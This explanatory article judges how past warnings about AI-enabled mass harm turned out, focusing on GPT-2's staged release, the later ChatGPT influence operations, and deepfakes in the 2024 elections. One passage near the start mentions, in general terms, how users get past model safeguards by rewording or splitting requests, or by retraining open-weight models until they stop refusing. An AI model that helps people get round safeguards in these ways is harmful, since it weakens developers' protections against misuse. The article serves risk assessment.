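# The track record of warnings that existing AI models would enable mass harm

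## What a warning about an AI model claims, and how its outcome is judged

Since 2019, artificial intelligence (AI) developers, academic researchers and government officials have repeatedly warned that a particular AI model, already public or about to be, would help people do harm on a large scale. The harms range from election disinformation and fraud to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Enough time has passed to compare many of these warnings with events. The comparison is difficult, partly because the people giving the warnings often didn't say who would do the harm, how much, or by when, and partly because a harm can fail to occur for several different reasons.

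### Models, releases and safeguards

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a huge body of text rather than from rules written by hand. When it predicts badly during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its internal units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. A chatbot such as ChatGPT combines one or more language models with an interface, filters and tools like web search. Image and voice generators learn in a broadly similar way from pictures and recordings. A user can give them a few photographs or a short sample of speech to make a deepfake, which is a realistic image, audio clip or video of a person, made or altered with AI.

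Releasing a model means letting outsiders use it. A company can offer access through its own app, or through a connection that lets other people's software send requests to the model. In both cases the model runs on computers the company controls, so the company can watch for misuse and cut a user off. A company can also publish the model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run in private and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, points out that nobody can recall published weights, because copies remain on private machines even if a hosting site deletes its own.

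Some developers release a model in stages, from smaller to larger versions or from few users to many, while watching for misuse. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that a developer uses to prevent misuse. They make it harder to say how dangerous a model is, because the same weights can be fairly harmless with good safeguards and much less so without them. Users sometimes get past safeguards by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. A determined user can also retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing.

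### Dangerous now, dangerous on release, dangerous later

Someone warning about an AI model might say that people can already do serious harm with it because it is public. Someone else might say that a model is finished but unreleased, and that people could do serious harm with it if the developer released it. A third person might say that the model itself is not very worrying, but that one of its successors will be.

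The statements about M itself are current-capability claims, meaning claims that a model already released, or ready for release, can enable a stated harm without further progress in AI. The statement about M's successors is a forecast of progress, which M's own record cannot refute. Speakers often make both kinds of claim in a single speech or paper without separating them. If M then causes no harm, a speaker who warned about M can point to a later model and claim vindication, and a critic can wrongly treat a forecast about later models as a failed warning about M.

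The claims also differ in how they can be tested. If M is public, investigators can look at what people have done with it. If the developer withholds M because of the warning, the best substitutes for evidence of public use are tests inside the company or the later release of a comparable model by someone else. A forecast about M's successors can't be tested until they exist, and if it has no end date, it can never be shown to be false.

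### The parts of a checkable warning

In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, complained that pundits have learned to sound as if they are making risky predictions when they aren't. They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can score them. Tournaments require people to assign an explicit probability to a well-defined outcome by a fixed date.

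Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask anyone analysing misuse to name the threat, how someone would carry it out, and the likely culprits and their resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. Combined with Tetlock's requirements, this means a warning about an AI model needs to specify six things: the model, the actor, the harm, the scale, the time window, and whether the harm *could* or *will* happen.

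The choice of verb may affect how people understand a warning. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people information such as the range of battery lives for a laptop, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked for natural sentences. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the maximum. In a further experiment, however, people took "can" to imply that the outcome was probable. The experiments did not cover warnings about AI, but if these work the same way, an expert may say "could" and mean the worst case, while the public hears a prediction. Odds expressed in words are also ambiguous. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a poll by Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, in which people's estimates of the probability conveyed by "fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%.

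Here is an invented warning of the familiar sort: "Voice generators like M could unleash a tidal wave of fraud." And here is a version that somebody could check:

> There is a 70% probability that, within twelve months of the release of M's weights on 1 March, criminals with no technical training will use M to imitate relatives' voices and take money from at least 20,000 people in the United States. Similar scams without AI took money from 5,000 people in the previous year.

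The previous year's figure is not strictly part of the prediction, but readers need it to tell a wave from the ordinary level of crime. Even this version is hard to check in practice, because a victim hears a voice and does not know which program produced it. A year without a wave would not prove the speaker foolish either, because someone who gives a 70% probability expects to be wrong three times in ten. Judging the probabilities requires a set of forecasts.

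A "could" warning needs a different test. If researchers give M to untrained volunteers, and the volunteers easily fool people who have agreed to take part, then the claim that criminals *could* use M this way is true, even if no criminal ever does. A weaker warning is that a harm cannot be ruled out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A warning of this kind describes what a developer knows, so the later absence of an attack does not contradict it.

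### Two senses of mass harm

"Mass harm" can mean one event with very many victims, or a great many separate harms. Legislators have tended to worry about the single event. California SB 53 (2025), a state law on the developers of the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". If fraudsters with cloned voices took $2,000 each from a million people, one phone call at a time, the total would be $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but no single incident would come near it. Those calls would bear out a warning of mass fraud, but not a warning of catastrophe as the law defines it.

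### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with a search engine, and 15 of a similar group of 100 succeed when they also have the model, then U = 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. A value of 1 would mean that the model made no difference.

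The ratio helps compare unlike tasks, but it can mislead when few people succeed without the model. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In a trial with ten people in each group, U would be infinite if one person succeeded with the model and nobody succeeded without it. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the change. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 5 gives U = 5, the value they offer as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. A rise from 200 in 1,000 to 400 gives only U = 2, though it means 200 more successes instead of four. Both raw numbers are therefore useful alongside the ratio.

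The meaning of "uplift" also depends on the organisation using it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* lists conflicting usages: RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI, whereas the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses the word for the help AI gives bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no humans.

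Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what was already possible without it. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people try and the obstacles they face. At the earlier success rates of 10% without the model and 15% with it, 200 attempts a year would lead to 30 crimes instead of 20, a marginal risk of ten crimes a year. If only two people a year attempt the crime, the same uplift produces one extra crime in a decade. If the model makes the crime look so easy that attempts double from 200 to 400, successes rise from 20 to 60. An uplift trial would not detect the increase in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people try.

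How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either older technology, such as web search, or existing closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private). A baseline that includes other AI models can rise with each release. If ten successive releases each raise the existing risk by 3%, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total has risen by 34%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this worry about compounding. SB 53 avoids part of the problem. It exempts information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model).

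Many warnings have come with no baseline. Kapoor and colleagues found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. Those six studies could not demonstrate any added risk on their own, though this did not make them wrong. Two and a half years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* still finds that most evaluations lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

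### Six outcomes

A warning can end in one of five ways. A sixth label covers harms that the prominent warnings largely passed over.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence that would place a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled warning | The stated harm occurred at about the stated scale and time, with AI contributing | Counts close to the stated figure, and cases in which investigators found AI use |
| Premature warning | The harm came later, from more capable models than the one in the warning | Little harm while people had the original model, then harm that investigators link to its successors |
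| False alarm | The harm did not come, although people had the means and the chance to cause it | Wide access, people with a motive, and records good enough to have caught the harm |
| Possibly averted harm | The harm did not come, and precautions taken after the warning may be the reason | A precaution with a known date that stood in the way of the harm; better still, blocked attempts |
| Unresolved warning | Too little time has passed, or too little can be observed, to say | A time window still open, or no reliable records |
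| Missed harm | A harm occurred although prominent warnings gave it little attention | Documented victims, and a look at what the prominent warnings of the time were about |

People disagree about borderline cases. Suppose the fraud in the invented warning has 6,000 victims in its first year and 25,000 in its third, with newer voice generators. The warning would look like a false alarm after the first year but turn out to be premature by the end of the third. The label therefore needs a date, because later events can always overturn "false alarm" but not "fulfilled". A premature warning still got something wrong, since anyone who restricted M because of it restricted the wrong model or did so two years early.

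It is harder to distinguish a false alarm from a possibly averted harm. When the predicted harm doesn't occur, people who issued the warning can claim without evidence that it worked, and people who resented the precautions can claim without evidence that they were unnecessary. Suppose that banks, alarmed by the warning about M, began calling customers back before large transfers. If losses were then lower at those banks than at similar banks without the practice, that would be real evidence of prevention. A precaution that criminals could easily have sidestepped would be very weak evidence.

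Weather forecasters have long been scored this way. *False alarms and close calls* reports that only about one in four American tornado warnings proved correct in 2003, but objects that a simple count of hits and misses gives forecasters no credit for near misses. Judging a warning about an AI model "premature" gives some of that credit. A success rate is meaningful for tornado warnings because they are numerous, similar and quickly resolved. Warnings about AI models are few and differ in almost every respect, so the percentage judged "correct" would mostly reflect which cases somebody chose to count.

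### What different kinds of evidence can observe

Release records show when people gained access to a model and what its developer saw afterwards. They can establish whether anyone had the means and the chance to do harm, but they reveal little about private use, especially of models with open weights. Incident counts, such as tallies of deepfakes during an election, include only what journalists and researchers noticed, and can rise simply because more people are looking. Complaints and victim surveys measure harm more directly, but victims often do not report it and may not know that AI was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, for most risks, systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited.

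Researchers can use controlled tests to find out whether a model could help someone cause mass harm. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, measures what a model produces by itself. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to have the model or not, so they can attribute a difference in results to the model. They can't ethically have participants carry out the real crime, so they use a safe substitute, which may be easier or harder. People in the comparison group may also secretly use a chatbot at home, which makes the model appear to help less than it does.

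Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence from such a trial should be. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, and would accept a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the limit for novel claims at 0.5%. The same result could therefore count as evidence for a warning under the 5% limit but be inconclusive under the 0.5% limit.

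Recorded forecasts show what experts expected before anyone knew the outcome, without relying on memories that may be self-serving. Misuse reports, in which developers describe accounts they have banned, document real attempts by offenders, but only those that a company caught and chose to publish. Security tests, in which specialists have a model try to break into a practice network, show what it can do under test conditions, which often don't include defenders trying to stop it.

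## Release records and monitoring: GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. Few warnings about an AI model are as well documented. OpenAI explained each step of the release, outside researchers tested the model, and several groups built similar models within months.

### The warning and the headline

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages. Given a few opening lines, it could continue in the same style for a page. In OpenAI's main example, it continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and invented a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), however, the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, could do badly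 on technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

The same announcement listed four malicious uses that OpenAI could "imagine" for such models:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating the production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automating the production of spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money

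OpenAI gave no likelihood, date or number of victims for the harms it listed, and its announcement barely identified who would cause them, so the warning is hard to check. The list also concerns "these models", meaning large language models in general, which leaves open whether the danger lay in GPT-2 or in its successors. OpenAI's conduct was more definite, because by withholding GPT-2 and publishing a version less than a tenth of the size, the company treated the harms as something people might do with GPT-2 itself, which amounts to a current-capability claim.

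The widely remembered phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, attributes the phrase to a flurry of media coverage. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. The headlines left out that doubt and presented four possibilities as a definite judgment. But the central point did come from OpenAI, which gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for holding the model back.

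### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. (OpenAI's early documents give slightly lower counts of 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller versions.) The company promised to discuss its strategy again within six months but did not commit to releasing the rest.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted staged release as a policy and published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. It judged this version's risk of misuse to be higher than the smallest version's but substantially lower than the full model's, and believed that many others could already train something similar. It also shared the two larger versions with selected partners.

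The version with 774 million parameters followed in August. OpenAI said then that misuse of this version, or a worrying result from a partner, could still change its plans. Neither did, and it released the full model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5 November. Other developers had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other researchers a complete example of a staged release.

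### What researchers found in the meantime

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's text. They gave each of the three larger versions the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations, and picked the three or four most readable. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The other two versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real articles.

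Hand-picked samples overstate how useful a model would be to a spammer, who can't read thousands of messages before sending them. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a script removed samples with common faults. They combined ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a score out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed inaccuracies and explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

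The last increase in size had added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument from marginal risk uses OpenAI's own August release as the baseline, so it doesn't show how much any version of GPT-2 added to what a propagandist could do with a few paid writers. It would have helped to compare the time and expertise people need to produce text of a given quality with and without the model. Solaiman and colleagues identified this measurement, but none of OpenAI's four partner projects set out to make it. They studied credibility, extremist use, detection and bias.

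Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California studied extremist uses of GPT-2. They collected writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists and anarchists, and trained a separate copy of the model further on each set. They checked the output for distinctive keywords and looked at how the texts clustered by topic, and found that it largely kept to the intended ideology. The experiment supports the claim that extremists could produce propaganda with GPT-2, at least if they had the skill to retrain it. The researchers did not test whether the propaganda would recruit anyone, or whether extremist groups were short of propaganda.

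OpenAI also built a detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector errs on 5% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be flagged wrongly. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, the number of wrongly flagged posts would fall to 990. Short texts, which include most social media posts, were also harder to classify.

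### What the monitoring could see

By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, and had consulted security experts and officials. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential offenders into three tiers: unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies.

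On the forums, Solaiman and colleagues saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, a small number of explicit plans, and no clear sharing of malicious code. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to the media attention in February, so the publicity around the warning may have created some of the interest in misuse that OpenAI was monitoring. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled offenders was less immediate than it had previously thought.

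Intelligence agencies and organised criminals, the top tier, don't plan their work on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by these groups. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI also could not see what people typed into copies of the model on their own computers. A successful fake would have looked like ordinary writing, and the detector was not accurate enough to find such text in bulk.

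Until November, OpenAI had released only the smaller versions of GPT-2, which it considered less risky, and close equivalents of the full model had been available elsewhere only since late August. The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" was therefore mainly about amateurs' use of weaker models. It is good evidence that GPT-2 did not set off a rush of amateur misuse, but poor evidence about less visible misuse.

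### Publicity or rehearsal

Many machine-learning researchers thought the February announcement was a stunt. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised academics' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media interest. In a reaction collected by the technology news site Packt Hub, machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. According to CSET, people who worked on AI policy mostly approved, welcoming an attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research even if this particular model was not especially risky.

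Interviews with those involved support parts of both readings. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI labs control access to their research, quotes a senior OpenAI employee whom it calls Cameron. Cameron recalled generating fake news about Theresa May in an airport and being startled by how good it was, and remembered people advising OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Cameron also said withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic, because staff wanted to change publication habits before the stakes rose and to frame the discussion before Google, which was working on similar models, started it on different terms.

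OpenAI wanted attention and was also worried about misuse. Shevlane points out that outsiders found these motives hard to separate because a lab can't claim that its model is dangerously capable without also claiming that it is capable, and researchers who compete for credit will take that as a boast.

Another complaint was that secrecy hampered defence. Rowan Zellers, who led a team building a similar model, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was *not* releasing such models, because researchers could not then prepare for opponents who built their own. Zellers and colleagues had argued that the best detector of machine-written news was the generator itself. OpenAI's tests partly contradicted this, because its most accurate detector used a different kind of language model, trained on samples of GPT-2's output. OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, so defenders could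 do useful work without the full model, although they could not properly check OpenAI's results.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that developers could make sustainable progress only if they considered how people might misuse what they release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

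If GPT-2's release was a rehearsal for more capable models, as its defenders say, the absence of harm from GPT-2 does not count against it, but the episode is also not evidence that anyone can recognise a dangerous model. A rehearsal should be judged by whether developers later behaved differently. Zellers's team and the AI company Hugging Face did so within months, both holding back models in 2019. Anthropic took the same approach much later, when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, though that does not prove that GPT-2 inspired the decision.

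### Whether withholding the model prevented anything

OpenAI could delay misuse only until someone else published an equivalent model. It knew this from the start, and by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

In late May, after about two months' work, Zellers's team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced GROVER, a model of the same type as GPT-2. The team built it to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to researchers who asked by email. Zellers told Shevlane that the vetting consisted of a web search for the person's name.

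In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a replica of the full GPT-2 model and a plan to publish it. Leahy had spent around 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of free computing time from Google. After a call with OpenAI, Leahy still planned to publish. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that the habit of caution was worth protecting. That argument persuaded Leahy to keep the replica private, and it turned out to be considerably worse than GPT-2.

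In August, two master's students at Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of computing time from Google. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, stresses that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. On standard measures of how well a model predicts text, the replica was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than OpenAI's August version. In September, the software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was easier to steer, for instance towards the style of a conspiracy forum.

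Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. That delay was longer than the one Stability AI achieved in 2022, when it tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

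Delaying GPT-2's release prevented harm only if someone would have used the model to cause harm during those months. The best test is what happened once the model was available. From late August, anyone with moderate skills could download a near-equivalent of GPT-2, and from November they could download the original. If many spammers and propagandists had been waiting, some sign of them should have appeared soon afterwards. In its November announcement, OpenAI named no attack that the delay had stopped, and the large-scale misuse that came later mostly involved much better models. "Possibly averted harm" is therefore a weak description of the case. The extra months may have helped some platform or researcher prepare, but nobody has measured such a benefit.

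Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team at the time, later suspected that withholding the model had backfired. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) argues that researchers built replicas partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that they would have built fewer if the company had published the model. Leahy's story gives this some support, since Leahy told Shevlane that making something off limits makes it more enticing. But the number of replicas matters less for misuse than the date of the first one. If OpenAI had published everything in February, offenders would have had a model of this quality about six months before the Brown students released theirs.

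The restriction could not have worked in the longer term, because training a similar model became much cheaper. Clark estimates that training a model like GPT-2 cost $50,000 to $100,000 in 2019 and $250 to $500 by 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the 2024 cost at around $20.

### AI-written propaganda since GPT-2

Since early 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations, in which people hide who they are while trying to sway public opinion or politics. The operations in these reports used OpenAI models far more capable than GPT-2. The reports show people misusing the models in ways OpenAI had warned about in its 2019 announcement, though usually reaching only small audiences.

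In February 2025 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT to write English comments attacking the dissident Cai Xia, and Spanish articles critical of the United States. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reported that the articles appeared on various Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. This use is very close to the first item on the 2019 list. Payment helped get the sponsored articles published, since a publication will print sponsored content whether or not its readers would have sought it out.

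Automated posting has been common too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, produced batches of short comments that then appeared on X and Telegram under the names of apparently unrelated users. The impact of such campaigns depended more on the accounts' reach and coordination than on the AI-written text, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a Chinese campaign to stir up opposition to American data centres, which a PC Gamer headline said had achieved "basically nothing".

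A more elaborate Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, whose website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that typical posts got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an operation spreads. Category three means activity on several platforms with some signs of reaching real audiences.

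The two campaigns that OpenAI described on 8 October 2026 did somewhat better. In the first, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre employed local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what it published was their own research rather than AI-written. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. In the second, Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists, and nearly 100 articles appeared under their names, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

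Operators in these campaigns also had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors that emphasized successes. One report claimed that a member of the European Parliament had responded. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI checked the claims and found that planting stories in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than running fake social media accounts. The Iranians' AI-written comments seem to have attracted little notice.

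This suggests that a shortage of text was never the main obstacle for propagandists. They also need accounts that people follow, or editors who will print their material, and a language model supplies neither directly. Solaiman and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2019. They noted that large platforms catch abuse largely through signals such as shared internet addresses and the timing of posts, which gave them some confidence that better text alone would not enable major misuse.

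However, this evidence is biased, because OpenAI sees only how its own models are used and may catch mainly the clumsier operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that offenders increasingly use several companies' models for different parts of a job. View and follower counts also measure exposure, and are weak evidence of whether anybody changed their mind. The published cases show that AI text doesn't make every propagandist effective, but a successful campaign could have gone undetected.

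### Clark's verdict and the four outcomes

In 2024, five years after he helped write the announcement, Clark concluded that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly with significantly better AI systems released far later. He also thought the consequences had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. In his view, people who understand a technology can foresee how others will misuse it but have a poor record of predicting when the misuse will happen, how much of it there will be and how much harm it will do.

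Clark is assessing his own work, and his essay gives no counts of spam or propaganda. He was also using the episode to argue against strict AI regulation, so humility about past warnings suited his case. OpenAI's later reports nevertheless support his view that the warning got the direction right for fake articles and fake posts. The announcement gave no date for the harms, but Clark admits that he and his colleagues thought they were imminent.

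He is a little hard on OpenAI when he says that the company pictured offenders as skilled as itself, whereas misuse at scale had to wait for tools that anybody could operate, such as ChatGPT. But nine months of watching the forums had improved the forecast by November 2019, when a report he co-authored warned that an easy public interface could let unskilled people misuse language models, and that nobody could predict when this would happen.

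| Warned use | Evidence on GPT-2 in 2019 | Evidence on later models | Outcome as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Readers found many samples credible; OpenAI found no campaign | Chinese operators placed AI-written articles on Latin American news sites | Premature; no proof of a large effect on opinion |
| Impersonation | No experiment; OpenAI found no case | Scammers used chatbots to pose as a dating agency | Premature if invented identities count; unresolved for text imitating real people |
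| Abusive or faked social media posts | Some discussion; OpenAI found no large-scale misuse | Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators produced comments in bulk, often for small audiences | Premature; mass production came, but mass influence remains unproven |
| Spam and phishing | Discussion on forums, but no sign of working code | Offenders used ChatGPT for help with phishing | Premature; the losses are a matter for fraud statistics |

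"Premature" here describes the warning as applied to GPT-2. A reader who took the announcement as a forecast about language models in general, with no deadline, could call it largely correct about how they would be used, though still not about the scale of that use.

The list in the 2019 announcement also left out low-grade content produced to make money online, which Clark thinks was probably the most disruptive use of language models up to 2024. The people producing it need not deceive anyone about who they are or wish anyone ill, so a search for malicious actors would have missed them. Clark gives no figures for the damage.

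## Incident counts: deepfakes in the 2024 elections and since

GPT-2 could only generate text, but by 2023 anyone with a web browser could also use AI to fake a photograph of an event that never happened or copy a politician's voice from a short recording. With elections due in 2024 in India, Indonesia, Taiwan, the United States and dozens of other places, people who had worried about machine-written news began to worry about deepfakes. Their warnings applied to a fixed period, and once the elections were over, several groups counted the AI-made material they could find.

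### Forecasts before the voting

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that language models' ability to persuade people one-on-one with "interactive disinformation" was "a significant area of concern", given the coming election. A month later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on CNBC that "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI-made falsehoods. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press in December 2023, "I expect a tsunami of misinformation", but said he had no proof and hoped to be wrong.

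In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces" and said that AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, quote both phrases in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which examines the use of deepfakes in that year's elections.

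Schmidt and Etzioni came closest to a checkable forecast, since both said what would happen and roughly when. But neither said how to measure a "mess" or a "tsunami". Altman explained how the harm would happen but not how much to expect. The Forum's statement covered all kinds of misinformation over the following two years, so a low number of deepfakes could not refute it.

Some people expected little effect. When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that it would not set off a tidal wave of misinformation. In May 2024 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, cautioned against fears that AI would directly affect election results. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* reported that they did think AI could erode confidence in the process. The sceptics were only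 a little more precise than the people they disagreed with, because both sides used terms that are hard to measure, such as "tidal wave" and "tsunami".

Incident counts can still help answer the narrower questions of whether AI fakes made up a large share of the falsehoods in circulation and whether any fake changed the result of a national election.

### What the counts found

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. The Turing Institute looked for fakes that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of June and July 2024, and IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* gives the institute's totals. In the United States, the News Literacy Project, an educational non-profit, collected viral falsehoods about the presidential race and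 the voting process, and drew lessons from them in *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*.

| Count | What it covered | Result | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 known uses of AI in 2024 elections worldwide | 39 involved no intent to deceive | Fakes that no journalist noticed or recognised as AI |
| Alan Turing Institute | Confirmed viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 in the UK; 11 in the French and EU elections combined | Fakes that stayed small or spread in private groups |
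| News Literacy Project | About 1,000 falsehoods about the US election | About 6% used AI | Private messages, and AI fakes filed under another heading |

The largest review, by Kapoor and Narayanan, depended on judgements about intent. They classed a false recording of a candidate as deceptive, but not a parody, an openly translated speech or an unintentional chatbot error. In 19 of the 22 cases where candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, the apparent aim was to improve their material rather than to mislead voters. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for a cloned voice to read to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

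For the 39 deceptive cases, the two authors estimated what a similar fake would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to show a hired stage actor and involve no AI. Comparing each fake with a version made without AI gives an estimate of marginal risk with a stated baseline, which most of the earlier warnings lacked.

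The cost argument is weaker for fakes made in bulk. At $300 each, 1,000 different fakes would cost a propagandist $300,000 without AI and almost nothing with it. The databases for 2024 contain no campaign of that kind, but a fake tailored to a single voter and sent privately is the least likely to end up in a database. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own earlier prediction.

Propagandists also used "cheap fakes", which need only ordinary editing or none. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Another video slowed down Kamala Harris's speech to make her sound drunk or ill. Cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in the News Literacy Project's collection, and more than 20 times as often as deepfakes in Bangladesh, according to Kapoor and Narayanan.

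These counts may have missed some AI fakes. If the News Literacy Project recognised only one in three and filed the others as something else, AI's share of its collection would rise from 6% to 18%, still a minority. Private messages are harder to allow for, because nobody has a sample of them. WhatsApp groups matter a great deal in countries such as India and Brazil, and outsiders can't search them.

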